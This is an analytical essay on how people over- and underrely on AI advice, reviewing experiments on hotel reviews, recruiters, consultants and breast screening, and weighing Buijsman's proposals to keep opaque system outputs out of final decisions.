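A person who receives advice from an AI system can accept wrong advice (*overreliance*) or reject right advice (*underreliance*). Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for the combined effect on yes-or-no decisions. In slightly different notation, let *p* be the probability that the person would be right on her own, and *q* the probability that the system is right. When she is wrong and the system is right, she switches to its answer in a share *a* of cases. When she is right and the system is wrong, she keeps her answer in a share *s*. If their errors are independent, and she never changes an answer that the system confirms, then:

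final accuracy = *pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*qa*

The first term covers cases where she and the system are both right. The second covers cases where only she is right and she keeps her own answer, and the third covers cases where only the system is right and she accepts its answer.

Across ten sets of experimental data, Berger and colleagues found that people switched to right advice in 34 percent of such cases and resisted wrong advice in 80 percent. A radiologist who behaved like this, and who was right 80 percent of the time with software that was right 90 percent of the time, would reach:

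0.72 + 0.064 + 0.061 ≈ 0.85

The software improves her decisions, but about half of its advantage over her disappears.

Buijsman adds that institutions improve over time by finding out why they went wrong, which is harder with an opaque system. Tesla's driving software once classified the full moon as an orange traffic light, which made cars slow down on the motorway. The reason for that error is easy to guess, but most errors are subtler. He admits that explanations may not yet help much with fixing errors, because developers who know why a network failed have few ways to correct it precisely.

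### Advice that people ignored

Buijsman's main example of underreliance is an experiment with hotel reviews. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people online whether each of 16 reviews was genuine or invented. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. They earned 12 cents for each correct decision. In testing, the system had classified about 86 percent of reviews correctly. Yet participants who saw its advice without explanations were right 55.5 percent of the time before seeing it and 53.9 percent after. Buijsman concludes that the system made no difference, despite being much more accurate than the participants, because they did not follow it.

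That conclusion leaves out how the researchers chose the reviews. To get enough examples of wrong advice, they picked reviews on which the system was right exactly half the time. Anyone who always followed it would have scored 50 percent. On these reviews the system was less accurate than the people it advised, so they lost little by ignoring it.

Participants switched in only 29.6 percent of the cases where they were wrong and the system was right, and kept their answer in 71.9 percent of the cases where they were right and the system was wrong. If they had behaved the same way on an ordinary sample of reviews, where the system was right 86 percent of the time, the formula gives a final accuracy of about 65 percent. The advice would have helped them considerably, but they would still have been more than 20 points less accurate than the system. Buijsman's point therefore holds only as a claim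 that people waste some of the system's accuracy, not that its advice has no effect.

Schemmer and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate the system was, which may partly explain their reluctance. But telling people the accuracy may not change much. In a 2019 experiment by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, which Buijsman describes, participants agreed with a system 81 percent of the time when told it was 95 percent accurate, and 75 percent of the time when told it was 60 percent accurate.

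### Recruiters who had a better system

The usual example of overreliance involves professionals. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview for a post that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone, and others received recommendations from one of three systems whose accuracy he had told them. He counted the last 32 applications and excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The results, adjusted for differences between recruiters and between applications, were as follows:

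| System | Accuracy of the system | Accuracy of the recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker | about 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Stronger | about 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Nearly perfect | over 99% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the stronger system did slightly worse than those with the weaker one, but the one-point difference could easily be due to chance. The gap was clearer on a score that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, though it was still at the edge of statistical significance. Ethan Mollick writes in Big Think that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with none, but the figures do not support this.

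The evidence for the difference in time is much stronger. It fits Dell'Acqua's theory that people stop paying attention when a system seems good enough to do the work for them. But inattention does not explain the rest of the table. Recruiters with the stronger system would have gained more than ten points by following it every time. Those with the nearly perfect system knew it was almost never wrong but still made mistakes on about 15 percent of applications. Experience made this worse, since the nearly perfect system raised accuracy by 17 points among less experienced recruiters and by only 11 among more experienced ones. Overriding good advice seems to have reduced these recruiters' accuracy more than inattention did.

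An experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom used the language model GPT-4, shows overreliance more clearly. On a problem that combined a statistical trap with misleading data, Mollick reports that consultants were right 84 percent of the time without AI and only 60 to 70 percent with it. Buijsman adds that consultants who had been briefly trained to use the model did even worse. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are far more capable, so these figures are a poor guide to how often consultants would go wrong today. But they show that professionals may not notice when a task is beyond a system that has just helped them with another.

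Better systems have not removed the difficulty. MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) describes experiments in which Alex Moehring and co-authors gave AI to radiologists and fact-checkers, again with disappointing results.

### Whether explanations help people rely on the right advice

Explanations could help if they let people tell good advice from bad. In the hotel experiment, half the participants also saw which words had influenced the system most. They switched to right advice in 38.9 percent of cases, compared with 29.6 percent for the other half, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They were no better at resisting wrong advice. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an experiment in which 126 people classified images, found almost the opposite. Explanations shown with confidence scores made people better at resisting wrong advice but less willing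 to accept right advice.

Each experiment showed an improvement from the explanations in only one of the two kinds of response. A person who becomes more sceptical of all advice will catch more errors but also reject more good advice.

Buijsman cites several other studies in which counterfactuals or lists of important features barely improved people's decisions. In some of these studies, participants were also no better at predicting what the system would do next. He infers that the explanations had failed to explain anything, so the studies cannot show that real understanding would be useless. This is plausible, but defenders of explanations need to say beforehand which ones should work, so that they cannot dismiss every failure in this way.

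Some experiments suggest that explanations help people when they make a system's answer easier to check. Buijsman cites studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues in 2023 and de Jong and colleagues in 2025, in which explanations designed this way reduced overreliance and improved performance. A person can see at once whether a route marked through a maze hits a wall, but a list of the words in a hotel review that influenced the system gives her nothing to verify. If ease of checking is what matters, an explanation could help people without revealing how the network works.

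Language models write explanations that are easy to read but often hard to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which such explanations on their own made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself. The same paper describes a trial in which 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tested a permanent warning, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each intervention reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but the interventions generally failed to help people rely on the model when they should. Some participants became more confident after relying on it badly.

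In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they were willing to rely on the system tended to use its explanations more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to be less willing to rely on it. The study found only a correlation, so people may have turned to the evidence because they already distrusted the system.

Telling people how accurate a system is sometimes helps them more than an explanation does. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-analysed an earlier hotel-review experiment and compared people who had seen a heat map over the text, which does not show how often the system is right, with people who had learned the system's accuracy. The second group was better at telling when to follow the system and when to trust their own judgement.

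### What laboratory tasks cannot show

Researchers often raise the number of errors in experiments so that they can study them. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) used 20 hotel reviews, 8 of which its model got wrong, although models of this type are usually right about 87 percent of the time. Fewer than one in a hundred women screened for cancer has it, so a radiologist reading the scans may see hundreds of correct results in a row before the software misses something. Experiments with frequent errors cannot show whether she would still be checking for mistakes by then.

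People also do barely better than chance at judging hotel reviews. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing good advice from bad takes some knowledge of the subject, which their participants mostly lacked. They also concede that asking people to answer before seeing the advice may make them cling to their answers. Professionals who see the advice immediately might follow it more often.

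Trials in working hospitals are much better evidence of what will happen to patients than experiments in which online participants work alone with a system for an hour, for a few cents per answer. A doctor works with the same system for years, hears how some patients fared, can ask a colleague and may have to defend her decision in court. Any of these differences could improve or worsen her reliance on the system. However, hospital trials seldom show why their results occurred.

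### Keeping the output out of the final decision

Because people find it so hard to correct a system's answer, Buijsman suggests that institutions avoid uses in which the output is the same as the decision, or close to it, as when software reports "biopsy" to a radiologist who must decide whether to order one. Like Müller, he asks that people be able to explain the final decision, not how the system works. An opaque system can then contribute at another stage, as it does in three cases he describes.

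The first comes from the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors have to recognise quickly. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues built a system that suggests hypotheses to consider and further tests that would reduce the uncertainty, but leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. If it suggests measuring lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, the doctor orders the test and reads the result herself. She can then justify her diagnosis by the lactate level and the signs of infection, without mentioning the software. The mathematicians who studied knots used their network in much the same way.

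Two radiologists normally read each breast-screening scan. A 2023 trial by Dembrower and colleagues tested pairing one radiologist with an AI system, each reading the scans independently. According to Buijsman, a flag from either was enough to send a woman for further tests, and the arrangement saved a great deal of work while finding more cancers.

Replacing one of two radiologists with software could increase the number of cancers found, even if the software is no more accurate than the radiologist it replaces. Suppose that each radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers and both miss the same 15. Together they find 85. If the software also finds 80, but its misses are unrelated to the remaining radiologist's, it will find 16 of the 20 that she misses, for a total of 96. False alarms add up in the same way, so follow-up tests have to be accurate and not too burdensome.

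The third case is a health insurer that Zerilli and colleagues described in 2019. Software scores each claim, and the insurer automatically pays those with high scores and regularly checks some of them. Employees assess the rest without AI, treating them as complicated cases instead of likely refusals, and pay a sizeable share. Everyone whose claim is refused can therefore ask a person for the reasons, while people whose claims are paid have little cause to ask. The insurer still needs to justify automatic payment, since other customers bear the cost of errors, but it can do so with a good record.

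### Newer results from breast screening

Two larger studies tested a less strict separation between people and software. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women, software gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious regions marked. Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for two radiologists without AI, and cut readings by 44 percent. Follow-up results in 2026 showed no increase in cancers diagnosed between screenings.

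These radiologists saw the software's output and had to decide how to interpret it. Buijsman warns against this arrangement, but it worked well here, and he concedes that there is no outcome-based argument against an opaque system that improves results in practice. The trial suggests that his pessimism about advice from opaque systems should not be a general rule, at least where well-trained people use a system for a narrow task they know well.

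The German PRAIM study, which Nora Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025, covered about 460,000 women. Radiologists who used the AI software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who did not. The radiologists chose when to use it, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. One feature of the software is close to Buijsman's proposal. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to look again. She had already formed her own opinion, and if she found something on the second look, she could give that finding as her reason.

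### Separate judgements and a tiebreaker

Berger and colleagues propose a stricter separation for decisions that cannot simply lead to another test. A person and an AI system judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. At least one person therefore reaches each final decision without the system's advice and can explain it without referring to the system.

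To test this, they recombined more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people in earlier experiments, including dermatologists judging skin lesions and doctors looking for lesions during colonoscopies. In all ten datasets, the tiebreaker procedure was more accurate than giving people the system's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It was also better in 11 of 16 comparisons with advice that came with explanations. In an experiment with dermatologists, adding explanations to the advice did not improve accuracy, while the tiebreaker procedure raised it by 3 points.

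The gain comes from how disagreements end. In 100 typical cases, the person and the system disagreed in about 34, and the system was right in 21 of these and the person in 13. People who received advice adopted it in 34 percent of the 21 cases and rightly resisted it in 80 percent of the 13. Tiebreakers sided with the system in 71 percent of the 21 and against it in 47 percent of the 13. The number of disagreements that ended correctly was therefore:

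with advice: 21 × 0.34 + 13 × 0.80 ≈ 17.5

with a tiebreaker: 21 × 0.71 + 13 × 0.47 ≈ 21

Always siding with the system would also have settled 21 correctly. So on these averages, people could insist on a human's reasons and lose almost no accuracy compared with the system alone.

Nobody in the experiments worked under this procedure, and a tiebreaker who knew that a colleague and the software had disagreed might behave differently. The procedure required a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task, which is expensive. It also did worse than explained advice in three comparisons, all involving hotel reviews, where a tiebreaker is hardly more accurate than a coin flip.

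### Choosing whom to examine is also a decision

One objection to Buijsman's proposal is that it only moves the unexplained decision to an earlier stage. Someone is still recalled for tests, or waits weeks while an employee examines her claim, because of a score that no one can explain.

Suppose the insurer's employees wrongly refuse 5 percent of the valid claims they examine. If the software sends them 10 percent of the valid claims from one district and 40 percent of those from another, they will wrongly refuse 5 in every 1,000 valid claims from the first district and 20 in every 1,000 from the second. The employees give reasons for each refusal, but those reasons don't include the fact that valid claims from the second district are four times as likely to be wrongly refused.

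Buijsman can reply that a decision to look more closely needs less justification than a refusal or a diagnosis, because it usually burdens the person less and the closer look can correct a mistake. A record of accuracy is often enough to justify a closer look, as it was for offering the biopsy. The insurer can also discover the difference by comparing how often the software refers claims from each district, without examining how the network works internally, as Krishnan argued about bias in general.

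This reply seems good for people the system singles out, but weaker for those it passes over. If the sepsis software never suggests the decisive test, the doctor may rule out sepsis for reasons that are sound but incomplete, and neither she nor the patient will know what is missing. A hospital can limit this danger by letting the software add tests to the standard list but never remove any. Similarly, when software adds a flag to a radiologist's own reading, every patient still gets at least the examination that radiologist would otherwise have given.

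### Skills that fade

Experts' reasons are worth little if the experts are losing the ability to judge. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of them before the centres introduced an AI system, and in 22.4 percent some months afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so the system may not have caused the whole decline, but the drop is large enough to be a serious warning that relying on AI may weaken doctors' skills.

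The risk of losing skills differs across Buijsman's cases. He notes that doctors who use the sepsis software still interpret test results and so keep that skill, but his argument assumes that they also remain good at choosing tests, which the software now does for them. The insurer's employees see only the unusual claims and may forget what an ordinary one looks like. A radiologist who reads every scan before seeing the system's output gets the most practice.

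The remedy is for people to keep doing some of the work unaided. Berger and colleagues cite early education research suggesting that students learn less well when they use AI as a crutch, and do better when they first try to solve a problem themselves. Hospitals could likewise have doctors work regular sessions without the software and measure how they do. These sessions would take time that the software was supposed to save, but without them a hospital would have nobody able to question the software or manage when it fails.

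### When the system is better than the expert

The proposal may also reduce accuracy. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes a radiologist who means to improve a decision but makes it worse by following her intuition and overruling a system that has outperformed the most experienced doctors.

Schemmer and colleagues give a condition for when a person improves on the system. The right answers she rescues from its errors must outnumber those she loses by rejecting good advice. In the notation used above, this means:

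*p*(1 − *q*)*s* > (1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *a*)

Suppose that she is right 90 percent of the time, the system is right 99 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Even if she catches every system error that she would not have made herself, the left side is only 0.009. The right side is 0.099 × (1 − *a*), so for the left side to be larger, she would have to accept more than 90 percent of the correct advice that contradicts her. In Berger and colleagues' data, people accepted 34 percent. As the system becomes more accurate, it becomes harder for anyone to improve on its results. Adding a second person to break ties would not help much either, because if both people miss a cancer that the software detects, they will outvote it.

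One answer is for an institution to use a system's superior accuracy without letting it make the final decision. In Dembrower and colleagues' trial, the radiologist cannot veto the software's flag, so a cancer that only the software detects still leads to further tests. The insurer automatically pays claims that the software recognises as valid, so it cannot overlook them. In both cases, people control only the step where somebody needs reasons, and the loss of accuracy is small because another test or a careful reading of the file can settle the matter.

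This answer fails where no further test exists and both possible errors are serious, as when a doctor has to choose at once between two treatments. Suppose the system alone would choose correctly for 97 patients in 100, and doctors who insist on their own reasons would do so for 93. Keeping the decision explainable then means that four more patients in every 100 get the wrong treatment. Buijsman's procedural arguments about autonomy and legitimacy still count in favour of insisting on reasons, but they do not show that the benefits always outweigh this harm. A hospital that insists on reasons should at least measure how many more patients get the wrong treatment as a result, and tell patients the figure.
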